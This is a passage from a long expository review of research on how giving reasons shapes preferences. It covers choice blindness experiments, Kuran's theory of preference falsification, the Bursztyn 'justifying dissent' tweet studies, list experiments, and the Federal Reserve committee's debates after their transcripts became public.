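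In the first experiment, 32 students rated how attractive they found Chinese characters. On a 50-point scale, ratings changed by an average of 7.85 points among students who deliberated and 5.83 among those who went by first impressions. A second experiment, in which 73 students rated paintings, found a smaller difference in the same direction. Half of the paintings came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston, and the students who deliberated were no better at telling them apart. In a third experiment, with 60 students and six flavours of jellybean, the average change was 4.72 points with deliberation, 3.19 with first impressions and 3.44 with no instructions. This suggests that deliberating made people less consistent, rather than that going by first impressions made them unusually consistent.

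These results have weaknesses too. The first two only just reached statistical significance. In the first experiment, the students who were supposed to think very hard spent less than five seconds on each character in the first session, so they are unlikely to have examined many reasons. The instructions also said that new research favoured whichever method people had been assigned, which may have encouraged them to perform it.

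Nordgren and Dijksterhuis think that people who deliberate weigh the attributes differently from one occasion to the next. If the results are right, they add to the poster study by suggesting that giving reasons makes a ranking less repeatable, as well as tilting it towards whatever is easy to say. Less repeatable preferences would also lower the students' agreement with jam experts, even if writing reasons did not favour any particular attribute.

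### Reasons for political opinions

Listing reasons privately doesn't always change people's positions. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked Americans recruited online for their positions on policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants first stated a position on a scale from 1 to 7. Then 65 people listed their reasons, and another 47 explained, step by step, how the policy would work. Everyone then gave their position again. The researchers measured extremity as the distance from 4, the middle of the scale.

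When people listed reasons for their position on a policy, the position stayed as extreme as before, but when they explained how the policy worked, it became more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can support an opinion with a value or something they have heard, which takes little knowledge, but that trying to explain how a policy works forces them to notice how little they understand. In another experiment, people with strong opinions were less likely to donate a 20-cent bonus to a group that shared their view if they had explained how the policy worked than if they had listed reasons.

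Later experiments did not reproduce the benefit of explaining mechanisms. By the original article's figures, the difference between the two groups' changes in extremity was almost exactly at the 5% significance threshold. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports preregistered repeats of that experiment with 306 and 405 people, and of the donation experiment with 343. People again felt they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but none of the key effects on their positions or donations was significant.

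*Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, FORRT's atlas entry on the original article, lists this as a failed replication, along with Walker, Zhang and Cheng's *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (2024). Walker and colleagues found that people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy, the opposite of the original result.

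The finding that listing reasons changed nothing is therefore more useful here than the one that made the article well known. It doesn't contradict the poster study, because the experiments differ in at least two ways. The students wrote about the posters before rating them, whereas Fernbach's participants had already stated a position. In the political experiment with liberal and conservative listeners, people likewise moved only if they wrote before they rated. Fernbach's experiment also measured extremity, which can miss a change of opinion. Someone who goes from 6 to 2 has reversed her opinion but counts as unchanged because she is still two points from the middle.

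### A comparison group that writes in private

Giving reasons can change a ranking even when nobody will hear them, so an experiment on public justification needs to separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the reasons. Suppose a researcher repeated the poster study with a third group, who wrote reasons knowing that they would have to defend their choice to a class, and 64% of them took an art poster. If the researcher compared them only with the controls, 95% of whom took one, the audience would seem to have made a difference of 31 percentage points. But the same share of the students who wrote reasons in private took an art poster, so comparing the two groups that wrote reasons would show no effect of the audience.

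The political experiment included people who expected no listener. Their average attitudes were much the same whether they wrote their thoughts before or after rating the policies, so the shifts towards a liberal or a conservative listener must have depended on expecting that listener.

Simonson's study of product choices had no such comparison. Neither group wrote reasons before choosing, but the students who expected to defend their choice of six-pack in class may well have rehearsed what they would say. Decoys influenced these students more, and some of that extra influence might also have appeared in students who wrote their reasons for choosing a beer and then threw the paper away.

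## Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

The students in the poster study wrote their reasons before they chose, but people often have to explain a ranking afterwards, such as when a personnel department asks a hiring panel why it put candidate B first. These later reasons might still influence the next ranking. This is hard to test with real choices, because someone who praises B after ranking him first probably preferred him already. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem by having people explain choices they had not made.

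### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed at the face they found more attractive. In six rounds, the experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice while looking at it.

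In three of those six rounds, the experimenter secretly switched the faces. He had hidden a card with the other face behind each photograph. When the participant pointed, he slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up a photograph of the face she had just turned down and explained why she had chosen it. The researchers call people's failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

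The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 switches to analyse. Participants showed some sign of noticing only 46 of these (13%) at the time. Adding the switches they picked out in an interview afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. Each participant had either two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Those with unlimited time noticed more often, but even when the faces were quite different, they caught no more than 27% of the switches at the time.

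The researchers compared the reasons people gave for switched and genuine choices. The two sets of reasons were about equally long, and raters who did not know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. Some reasons could not have been behind the original choice. A participant might say she chose a woman for her dark hair, for example, when she had really chosen a blonde. Psychologists call a sincere but made-up explanation a confabulation. Other participants described the face they had really chosen, praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Many reasons, such as that the woman had a nice face, would have suited either picture.

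A listener therefore couldn't tell from these general qualities whether a reason was given for a choice the person had actually made. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also make up many of their reasons for genuine choices, which would fit Nisbett and Wilson's results with the stockings. But two explanations can score the same for detail and confidence when only one is true.

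### Choosing again

In the usual experiment on whether making a choice changes later preferences, people rate some paintings, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen painting's rating tends to go up and the other one's tends to go down. Psychologists had long believed that choosing changes preferences, but Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that this pattern can appear even if choosing has no effect. Ratings are imprecise, and someone who chooses painting A probably liked it slightly better all along, so her next rating is likely to favour A. Chen and Risen found the same pattern when people chose after both ratings, when the choice could not have affected either.

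The card trick avoids this problem because the experimenter switches randomly selected choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the trick with 40 people in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013). After explaining a choice, participants rated both faces. They then went through all the pairs again without any switches, and finally rated every face on its own.

Participants chose the same face again in 93% of the ordinary pairs but only 57% of the switched ones. When they had not noticed the switch, they did so 44% of the time, so they more often chose the face they had originally rejected. In the final ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points higher than the other in ordinary pairs and 0.2 points higher in switched pairs.

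People may grow to like a face just because they have looked at it for longer. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment with another 40 people. Half went through the card trick without the ratings, and chose the same face again in 83% of ordinary pairs and 62% of switched ones. The other half looked for ten seconds at a face they knew they had chosen or rejected, without explaining anything. They chose the same face again 88% of the time after looking at the chosen face and 78% of the time after looking at the rejected one.

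The evidence that looking longer can't explain the effect is weaker than Johansson and colleagues suggest. They rely on 62% being significantly lower than 78%, but the fairer comparison is between a drop of 22 points and a drop of 10. With only 60 choices behind each percentage, chance could easily produce that difference. The drop of 37 points in the first experiment is more convincing, but that experiment had no comparison group that only looked. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of believing one had chosen a face from the effect of explaining why.

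The change may not last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who typed their reasons. For half the pairs, participants chose a face without having to give a reason. The table shows results for the 25 people who also completed a follow-up. It gives how much more attractive they later rated the chosen face than the other face in the pair, in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

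| What participants did | Same day | About 16 days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only chose | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained a switched choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a choice they had actually made seems to have strengthened participants' preference, as the commitment route predicts, but they also saw the chosen face for longer, which may have contributed. Two weeks later, neither kind of explanation had a detectable effect.

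### Altered answers to political questions

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found a longer-lasting change. They asked 140 people at Lund how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as having the Swedish state take over schools from local councils. Participants answered on a tablet by marking a line from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The experimenter then went through four of their answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the scale, so someone who had answered 80 might see a mark at 25.

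The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group read each proposal aloud and said what their mark meant, for instance that they disagreed to some extent. The other group did the same and then explained why they held that view. Everyone could press a button to correct an answer, and the experimenter pointed this out to anyone who hesitated. Participants rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The researchers repeated the experiment with 232 people.

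In both experiments, participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. The table shows the average shift from the original answer towards the altered one, in points on the 100-point scale. These averages were calculated from the researchers' combined estimates for both experiments.

| Response to the altered answer | Task | Minutes later | About a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
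| Accepted it | Stated the answer | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it | Stated it and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected it | Stated the answer | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it | Stated it and gave reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |

When people accepted an answer that the software had altered, giving reasons for it added about 10 points to the shift (95% interval 3.4 to 16.1). This extra effect was just as large a week later. By then, 41% of the ratings for accepted altered answers in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer, compared with 12% and 17% for unaltered answers.

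The researchers randomly chose who had to give reasons, but they did not control who accepted the altered answers. People who had to give reasons corrected more of these answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second), perhaps because some noticed the error while looking for an argument. These differences were not statistically significant, but the accepted answers in the two groups may still have come from different kinds of people. When the researchers counted every altered answer, corrected or not, giving reasons increased the shift by only 3.0 points in the first experiment and 3.4 in the second, and neither increase was significant.

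This could bias the 10-point gap in either direction. People were more likely to correct strong opinions they felt sure of, so the reasons group may have kept more of the weak ones, which are presumably easier to change. But a weak opinion starts near the middle of the scale and doesn't have as far to move. In the first experiment, people's initial confidence did not predict how far they moved later, which gives some support to the researchers' view that giving reasons made the difference.

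### Inference, consistency or persuasion

Both Lund articles favour the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people often work out their own attitudes the way they work out someone else's, from what they have said and done. A person who believes she marked "disagree" concludes that she disagrees. This would explain why people who accepted an altered answer moved almost 20 points without giving any reasons.

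Other experiments fit the same idea. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people thought they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see, though there was nothing to choose between. They later rated the "chosen" option higher, but only if they believed that they, rather than a computer, had made the choice. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected an outcome they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action, and that this rejection changed their later preferences.

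People might also change their answers because they want to be consistent. One version of this explanation is cognitive dissonance, but someone who believes the altered answer is her own has no conflict to feel uncomfortable about. Another is that she wants to look consistent to the experimenter who heard her defend the answer. Strandberg and colleagues accept that giving reasons aloud may work partly as a public commitment.

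The remaining explanation is self-persuasion, in which people are convinced by the arguments they have just produced. Someone who gives reasons for an altered answer she has accepted is engaging in defensive bolstering of a position she never took, and she may find those reasons convincing. This fits the extra 10 points. It fits less well with another result from the second experiment, in which people who talked longer about an accepted answer moved no further than people who were brief, although a longer speech need not contain a better argument.

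People who eventually corrected an altered answer shifted slightly more towards the altered position the longer they spent on it. The researchers noticed informally that these people often began to argue for the altered answer before they backtracked. If that is what happened, making an argument can have some effect on people's views even after they reject it.

The most useful comparison for separating these accounts is between people who only stated an altered answer and people who explained it. Both groups could form the same false belief about what they had answered, but only the second had to produce arguments. If that belief were all that mattered, both groups should have moved equally far. The comparison doesn't isolate persuasion, though, because explaining an answer aloud is also a stronger public commitment than stating it. Explaining may also give people more evidence about themselves,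 since hearing themselves defend a view is another reason to conclude that they hold it.

Strandberg and colleagues did not include two groups that could separate these possibilities. People in one group, working alone, could write down their reasons for the altered answer and throw them away, as in the poster study. If their views shifted as much as those of people who spoke to the experimenter, public commitment could not explain the extra shift. People in the other group could read a stranger's arguments, which would give them similar content but no information about themselves.

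Their result also doesn't apply directly to a panel member who knowingly reports a false ranking, because she remembers that B was not her choice. A 1954 experiment by Janis and King, described by Strandberg and colleagues, is closer to her case. Participants argued for an estimate, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. They knew that the position was not their own, but they moved towards it more than people who made no arguments. This suggests that she could persuade herself even while remembering what she had chosen. However, the participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

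### How many people really miss the switch

One objection to the face experiments is that the options may have been so similar that people had no real preference. In the 2005 study, similarity made no detectable difference to how often people noticed a switch. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched samples of jam and tea that shoppers had just chosen in a supermarket. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. They were choosing between products they might buy, though the choice had few consequences for them.

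Low stakes are harder to rule out as a reason why people don't report a switch. Researchers have extended the method to moral questions, pensions and, in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people's comparisons of AI systems' answers, but a wrong answer in such experiments usually has no consequences. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* analysed what people wrote about switched investment and pension choices when they did not report the switch. Only 20% of these responses implied a significant change of preference, and 62% still reflected the original preference. Some people evidently fail to report a switch without adopting the option they were given.

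The number who notice also depends on how researchers ask. In the Singapore experiment, participants reported 17% of the switches at the time, and 38% of participants reported at least one. When asked afterwards in a questionnaire whether they had noticed any problems, 75% said they had. When the researchers finally explained that some people had seen switched faces, 81% said they must have been in that group. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later answers may be guesses. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) cites a similar gap in a study of pedestrians, where 68% failed to report a change of identity at the time and 40% still failed to report it in a questionnaire afterwards.

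In the 2005 experiment, by contrast, asking first whether anything had seemed odd would have added only one switch to the total. The Lund researchers asked in person, while the Singapore team asked on paper. Participants may have been reluctant to accuse an experimenter to his face, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled out reluctance to mention a switch. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted a switch, and many were surprised to learn that one had happened. But in three experiments reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have felt freer to mention switches they would have noticed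 anyway, or they may have checked more carefully because they trusted the experimenter less.

Pupil measurements have produced conflicting results. The 2013 article cites an experiment, then unpublished, in which people's pupils widened when they reported a switch but not when they missed one. The researchers took this as evidence that people who didn't report a switch hadn't noticed it, and as evidence against dissonance. The 2025 article *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that pupils widened after every kind of switch, whether or not people mentioned it. It concludes that people detect the switches but hesitate to report them. A person's pupils might respond to something she isn't aware of, so the measurements can't show what she knew, but the 2025 results weaken the earlier argument against dissonance.

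Politeness explains why someone would keep quiet about a switch better than it explains the ratings a week later. A participant who had noticed the altered answer and said nothing could have given her real opinion on the paper form. To keep up the pretence, she would have had to remember which answers the software had altered and change her ratings to match.

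## Opinions people hide, and reasons that make them safe to state

A hiring panel member who privately prefers the order A, C, B but reads out B, C, A knows that she is defending a ranking she doesn't hold, unlike the people in the Lund experiments. Kuran (1987), in *Chameleon voters and public choice*, sets out when to expect people to falsify their preferences in this way. He defines a private preference as the one a person would express in a secret ballot. If enough people misreport theirs, a policy that few of them favour can have strong public support.

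### What a speaker weighs

Kuran developed the theory in his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing it, describes a person who can state any position from 0 to 100 and gets three kinds of utility, the economists' word for how much something is worth to someone. The value of stating position *y* is a sum:

*V*(*y*) = *O*(*y*) + *R*(*y*) + *E*(*y*)

*O* is the value to her of the resulting policy, and *R* is the value to her of how other people treat her for saying *y*. *E* is her satisfaction from saying what she thinks, which shrinks as *y* moves away from her private position.

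Suppose, with invented numbers, that she privately favours 30, everyone around her says 70, and the policy will be the average of all the stated positions. If she says 30 instead of 70, the average falls by 40/*n* points in a group of *n* people. Suppose also that each point is worth 0.5 to her, speaking out loses her 5 in reputation, and sincerity is worth 3.

| What she gains or loses by saying 30 | Group of 4 | City of a million |
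| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy outcome | +5 | +0.00002 |
| Reputation | −5 | −5 |
| Sincerity | +3 | +3 |
| Total | +3 | −2 |

In the city, the outcome would have to matter to her about 100,000 times as much before it changed her decision. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, therefore leaves the outcome out of his model of revolutions and keeps only reputation and sincerity. This omission suits large publics better than small groups. A member of a hiring panel, or of a committee that publishes its debates, has some influence on the result, which gives her a reason to speak up that a citizen lacks. Her colleagues' opinion of her may also matter more to her than a stranger's would.

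A theory has to include people's desire to be sincere to explain why they don't all change sides at once. In an earlier theory by Gordon Tullock, people join a revolution as soon as they would gain more from joining than from staying loyal. Kuran points out that some supporters of the Shah of Iran held out, at great risk, even after he had fallen. He argues that pretending to change sides would have been harder for them than it was for lukewarm supporters.

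### From one open opponent to nine

In the 1989 model, each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition, and each camp can reward its supporters better as it grows. A simple version shows how this produces a tipping point. Let *S* be the opposition's share of public support, and let *x* be a person's private sympathy for it, from 0 to 1. If reputation and sincerity count equally, backing the opposition is worth *S* + *x* and backing the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*), so the person backs the opposition when *S* exceeds 1 − *x*. Someone with a sympathy of 0.8 waits until about 20% of people are openly opposed. If reputation counted twice as much, the same person would wait for 35%, with no change in private opinion.

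The share she waits for is her threshold. Granovetter (1978) had used the idea to explain riots, which become safer to join as the crowd grows. Kuran's best-known illustration has ten people, and the thresholds below, in percent, produce the result he describes.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
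| After | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

Person 1 opposes the government whatever anyone else does. That is 10% of the group, too few for anyone else to join, so the opposition stays at one. Then something, perhaps an insult from an official, lowers person 2's threshold from 20% to 10%. Person 2 joins and brings the opposition to 20%, which is enough for person 3. Person 3 brings it to 30%, which is enough for person 4, and so on up to person 9. Person 10 never joins, because his threshold is 100% and the opposition can't reach that without him.

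The average threshold has fallen only from 47% to 46%. If person 3's threshold had been 30% instead of 20%, opposition would have stopped at two people after the same change in person 2. So an observer who knew roughly how unhappy people were on average could not have predicted the outcome. The ten people couldn't have predicted it either, since none of them can see the others' thresholds.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies this reasoning to the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe. The main case in the 1989 article is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy ended, a CIA study called the country an island of stability. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told his associates that the Shah would survive.

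The theory predicts surprise on this scale, but people would also have been surprised if many Iranians really did change their minds within a year. Asking Iranians afterwards doesn't settle which happened because, as Kuran himself notes, people who were content with the old government have a good reason to claim after a revolution that they always hated it.

Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, avoided this problem by paying people to have particular preferences. In one version of their game, 12 players each chose between X and Y. Players earned 9 times the share of the group that chose the same option if it was their assigned favourite, and 3 times that share if it wasn't. Everyone's favourite was X at first, and the researchers switched one person's favourite to Y in each round. With these payments, players who favour Y do better by choosing it openly once four of them do so together.

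The researchers tested whether a group would keep choosing X after most of its members had come to prefer Y. This was uncommon, but it did happen when conformity paid well enough. The result supports the theory's logic and suggests that its most dramatic case, in which most people hide what they prefer, needs strong pressure. It doesn't show how much pressure people feel outside the laboratory, because earning a few dollars for agreeing with the group is not much like fearing the loss of a job or a friend.

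### When people withhold their arguments too

The 1989 model takes private preferences as given. In the book, Kuran argues that falsification eventually changes them, including those of people who have never hidden anything.

Kuran argues that to be convincing, someone who pretends to favour a policy must also offer arguments for it and keep quiet about what she knows against it. He calls this knowledge falsification. People can think through only a few issues alone, and on the rest they depend on the facts and arguments that others mention. If those others all leave out the same objections, a listener will form a sincere opinion from a one-sided selection.

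Suppose that two of the four panel members ranking the three hiring candidates know that B's long experience consists mostly of jobs he did badly. They expect the chair to favour B, so they praise his experience and say nothing else. The other two members give experience a weight of 0.7 and score B at 8 for it, which produces totals of 7.1 for B, 6.0 for C and 5.5 for A. If they had heard what their colleagues knew, they might have scored B's experience at 4, which would have lowered his total to 4.3 and changed their ranking to C, A, B.

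A secret ballot would reveal what the two silent members really think of B. The other two would sincerely write B, C, A, so the ballot would not reveal C, A, B, a ranking they never formed. Anonymity can therefore recover opinions people are hiding, but not the opinions they would have formed if others had spoken freely.

Kuran thinks the damage can grow over generations. Older people may dislike an institution but never say so. The young then grow up without hearing the objections and support the institution sincerely, so in time few people have objections to hide. He expects the effect to be weaker where people can learn from their own experience, such as seeing that the shops are empty, and where a few critics keep talking or news arrives from abroad.

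This part of the theory matters most to anyone studying rankings, and it has the least direct evidence. Kuran relies on the long histories of Eastern European communism, the caste system in India, and policy on race in the United States, where it is hard to tell arguments people suppressed from arguments they had heard and rejected. In the political experiment with liberal and conservative listeners, people's ratings moved together with the arguments that came to mind, which makes one step plausible, but nobody was withholding anything. Researchers could test the claim by giving some members of a group relevant facts, pressuring half of those members to agree with a senior colleague, and then asking the members who weren't given the facts for confidential rankings.

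### A reason that others will accept

If people hide opinions because of what others would think of them, a respectable reason should lead some of them to state those opinions, even if it changes nobody's mind. *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Democrats who opposed "defunding the police", a campaign to cut police budgets that spread after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. In an October 2021 survey, only 25% of Democrats supported cutting police spending in their own area. Yet in another survey, 80% of Democrats expected significant or strong backlash if they opposed the campaign on social media, where others might take them for racists.

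The team explains this by what listeners can infer about a speaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people would speak against the campaign anyway and that 30 of them are prejudiced. A listener who assumed that any one of them was prejudiced would be right 60% of the time. Now a respected newspaper publishes evidence that police cuts increase violent crime, and it persuades 25 unprejudiced people, who also speak. The prejudiced share falls to 30 out of 75, or 40%. Because speaking is now safer, 15 more unprejudiced people, who already agreed before the article but had kept quiet, speak too, and the share falls to 33%. The 30 prejudiced speakers also benefit, since listeners have less reason to suspect any one speaker of prejudice.

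To isolate this effect, the researchers had to keep persuasion the same for everyone. In October 2021 they recruited Democrats and independents willing to connect their Twitter accounts to the survey. All of them read a *Washington Post* article in which a Princeton criminologist argued that more police officers mean less violent crime. They could then join a campaign against defunding the police, and those who declined left the study. The rest saw the article again, and the researchers asked whether they would allow a tweet from their account that said they had joined the campaign and linked to the article.

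The tweet came in two versions that differed by one word, saying that the person had seen the article either before or after joining. Readers could suppose that the article was the reason for joining only if the person had seen it before. Both versions were literally true, because everyone had seen the article twice.

Of the people offered the "after" version, 55% agreed to post it, compared with 66% of those offered the "before" version. These figures combine the original experiment (523 people, a 12-point gap) with a repeat a year later (535 people, a 9-point gap). The researchers told participants that the tweets would go out once the survey had reached every county in the United States, but recruited fewer people than there are counties, so no tweet was ever posted. They accept that this misled people, but preferred it to adding to a real political campaign.

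### Whether the word itself made the difference

To check whether "After I joined" simply sounds odd, Bursztyn and colleagues used the same wording for causes that carry little stigma. For a tweet about saving the Amazon rainforest, 79% agreed to post the "before" version and 83% the "after" version. For a tweet about abolishing daylight saving time, the figures were 79% and 75%. Neither difference was significant.

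These comparisons are good evidence but not proof, as the team acknowledges. A supporter of the rainforest might prefer "after" because it shows that she didn't need persuading, and this could cancel out an advantage of "before". This explanation is less plausible for daylight saving time. Posting rates near 80% also leave less room for any wording to raise them.

People showed little sign of expecting the "before" tweet to win over more of their followers. When the researchers asked another 501 people to guess what share of followers would join the campaign after seeing the tweet, the average guesses were 27% for "before" and 25% for "after", a gap that chance could explain. In another experiment, 402 people chose between a tweet with the article and one without, then explained their choice. A quarter of those who saw the "before" version said it showed why they had joined, compared with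 15% of those who saw "after". Only about 7% in either group mentioned persuading anyone.

A less credible reason should give less protection. In a version with 1,017 people who only said whether they would post, the "before" wording raised willingness from 57% to 67% when the tweet mentioned the Princeton professor and the scientific evidence. Without those details, willingness rose from 57% to 62%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the experiment was too small to show that the two increases differ.

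These results are the clearest example so far of the reporting route. The article may well have changed some people's views, but it had the same chance to do so in both groups, and everyone had already joined the campaign by the time the wording of the tweet mattered. The groups differed in how people expected to look to others. The experiment also shows how little a stated reason can reveal about the part it played in a decision. A reader of the "before" tweet would conclude that the article had led the person to join. In some cases it probably had, and in others the person had held that opinion for years and was glad to have the article.

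The people who refused to post kept quiet rather than tweeting in favour of defunding the police. Kuran calls this self-censorship and distinguishes it from falsification, in which a person pretends to have a preference she doesn't. So the experiment tests his account of social pressure more directly than his account of lying. Silence is enough for the claim about withheld arguments, because a person who doesn't post the tweet doesn't pass on the article either.

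### How audiences judged the speakers

People are right to expect a better reception when they give a good reason for an opinion. Bursztyn and colleagues showed 1,040 other Democrats and independents a tweet that an earlier participant had agreed to post. These readers guessed whether that person had also agreed to a $5 donation to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation for Black Americans, and could deny the person a $1 bonus at no cost to themselves.

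The team ran similar experiments about a campaign to deport all illegal Mexican immigrants immediately. Republicans and independents first watched a clip of the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson arguing that illegal immigrants commit more violent crime. The audience was again Democrats and independents, who guessed whether the person had donated to a charity for children at the border.

| Measure | Police: "after" | Police: "before" | Deportation: "after" | Deportation: "before" |
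| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed to post the tweet | 55% | 66% | 47% | 64% |
| Audience guessed that the person had donated | 27% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Audience denied the bonus | 47% | 40% | 80% | 74% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Audiences treated the speakers only modestly better, however, and three quarters of audience members still punished a supporter of deportation who had an excuse. When the researchers showed 506 people the police tweet without mentioning the professor or the scientific evidence, they hardly distinguished between "before" and "after". The linked article still gave the professor's credentials, so most people presumably judged the tweet without opening the article.

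A reason also protects a speaker only if they could plausibly have come across it without already holding the stigmatised view. If only bigots watch a channel, citing it identifies the speaker as a bigot. People who want to silence an opinion can therefore attack the reputation of whoever supplies the arguments for it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a vocal minority can silence a majority in this way. Kuran's argument implies that listeners would then miss the evidence as well as the opinion.

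### Estimating what people hide

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't assign preferences, so they must estimate hidden ones. One method is the list experiment. They randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would rather not work for a woman". People report only how many statements they agree with, not which. If the average is 1.8 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, the extra 0.3 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 30% of people agree with it. If only 18% agree when an interviewer asks them directly, about 12% seem to be hiding their opinion.

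The method protects people only if their answer is neither the lowest nor the highest possible. Someone who agrees with all five statements would reveal the sensitive opinion by answering "five", so she may answer "four" instead. Adding a sensitive statement can also change how people read the harmless ones. Careless answers cause another error, because people who guess tend to give higher numbers when the list is longer. If 10% of people pick a number at random, an opinion that 2% hold will appear to have about 7% support.

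List experiments are also imprecise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error on that 30% is about plus or minus 12 points, compared with about 3 for a direct question to all 1,000. The true figure for the 12% who seem to be hiding something could therefore be zero. The method also estimates only a share of the group, so it could estimate how many panel members in a large organisation privately put the second-choice candidate first, but not whether a particular member did.

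The alternative is to ask one group in confidence and another in public, as Simonson did with his students. *Threshold Disclosure* (Bursztyn and Fasnacht, 2026) did this with a vote at the University of California, Berkeley, on whether transgender women should take part in women's sports. Public voting nearly doubled abstention and reduced support for the stigmatised option.

Abstention can make it look as if people voted against their real opinions in public. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people support the stigmatised option in a secret vote, and that 20 of those 60 abstain from a public one. Support falls from 60% to 50% of the votes cast, although nobody has voted against their real opinion. A researcher who looked only at the votes cast might mistake the abstentions for false votes. Bursztyn and Fasnacht also tried a system in which each voter sets a threshold that determines whether and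 when their vote becomes public. This removed the distortions from both abstention and false voting while still revealing a third of the individual votes.

People may hide their opinions even in a confidential interview, because an interviewer is still listening. A post on the economics site Econlib reports confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, 88% of whom said they had pretended to be more progressive than they were to succeed socially or academically. One reader asked whether that answer might itself be a falsified preference. The students could have been saying what the interviewers seemed to want to hear, and there is no way to tell without a second group who answered under different conditions. The question asked whether students had ever done this, so the 88% includes anyone who did it once.

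### Public answers that people mean

Both methods use the gap between private and public answers to measure insincerity. But a person can give different answers in the two settings and mean both. The panel member may privately like a candidate because he would be good company at lunch. In the meeting she sees herself as acting for the organisation and ranks him third. She doesn't do this out of fear, and she might say that being in the meeting made her remember what the ranking was for.

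Kuran defines private preferences by what people would express in a secret ballot. This makes them measurable, but not more genuine. If people construct many of their preferences when asked, as Slovic argues, they can do so in a polling booth too.

Rasmusen points out that Kuran's theory also assumes that the outcome a person would like is the same as the position she would find most satisfying to express (both are 30 in Kuran's example). The two can differ. A homeowner might be better off if nobody built flats on her street, and still want to be someone who speaks up for new housing. In a secret ballot among a million voters, her reputation is safe and her vote has almost no effect on the outcome. By Kuran's own calculation, that leaves only the satisfaction of expressing a position, so she would vote for the flats. Her vote would then reflect what she likes to stand for, which may be quite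 different from what she would choose if the decision were hers alone.

Duffy and Lafky follow Kuran in requiring that falsification be unpleasant for the person who does it, which would exclude the panel member who is comfortable with both of her rankings. Discomfort is hard to measure, but behaviour can provide evidence of it. In the tweet experiment, people who had joined the campaign declined to say so in public, and changing one word made some of them willing. Their silence seems unlikely to have reflected a second sincere opinion about the police.

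## Central bankers after their debates became public

In October 1993, members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that staff had kept typed records of what they said in closed meetings. They soon expected outsiders to read every word of their later meetings too, after a five-year delay. Economists have compared the debates before and after this change to see how experts making real decisions respond to a new audience.

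### How the committee decides

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets eight times a year. Its main decision is a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which American banks lend to each other overnight. The full committee has 19 members: seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington, including the chair, and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. All of them speak at meetings, but only 12 vote: the governors, the president of the New York bank, and four of the other presidents in rotation.

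Alan Greenspan chaired the committee from 1987 to 2006. Under him, each meeting had two main discussions. In the first, members gave views on the economy that they had prepared over several weeks, and Greenspan said little. In the second, staff set out the policy options, Greenspan proposed a rate, and the others responded. The committee then voted, usually unanimously or nearly so. Members therefore knew what Greenspan wanted when they discussed policy, but knew less about his views when they discussed the economy.

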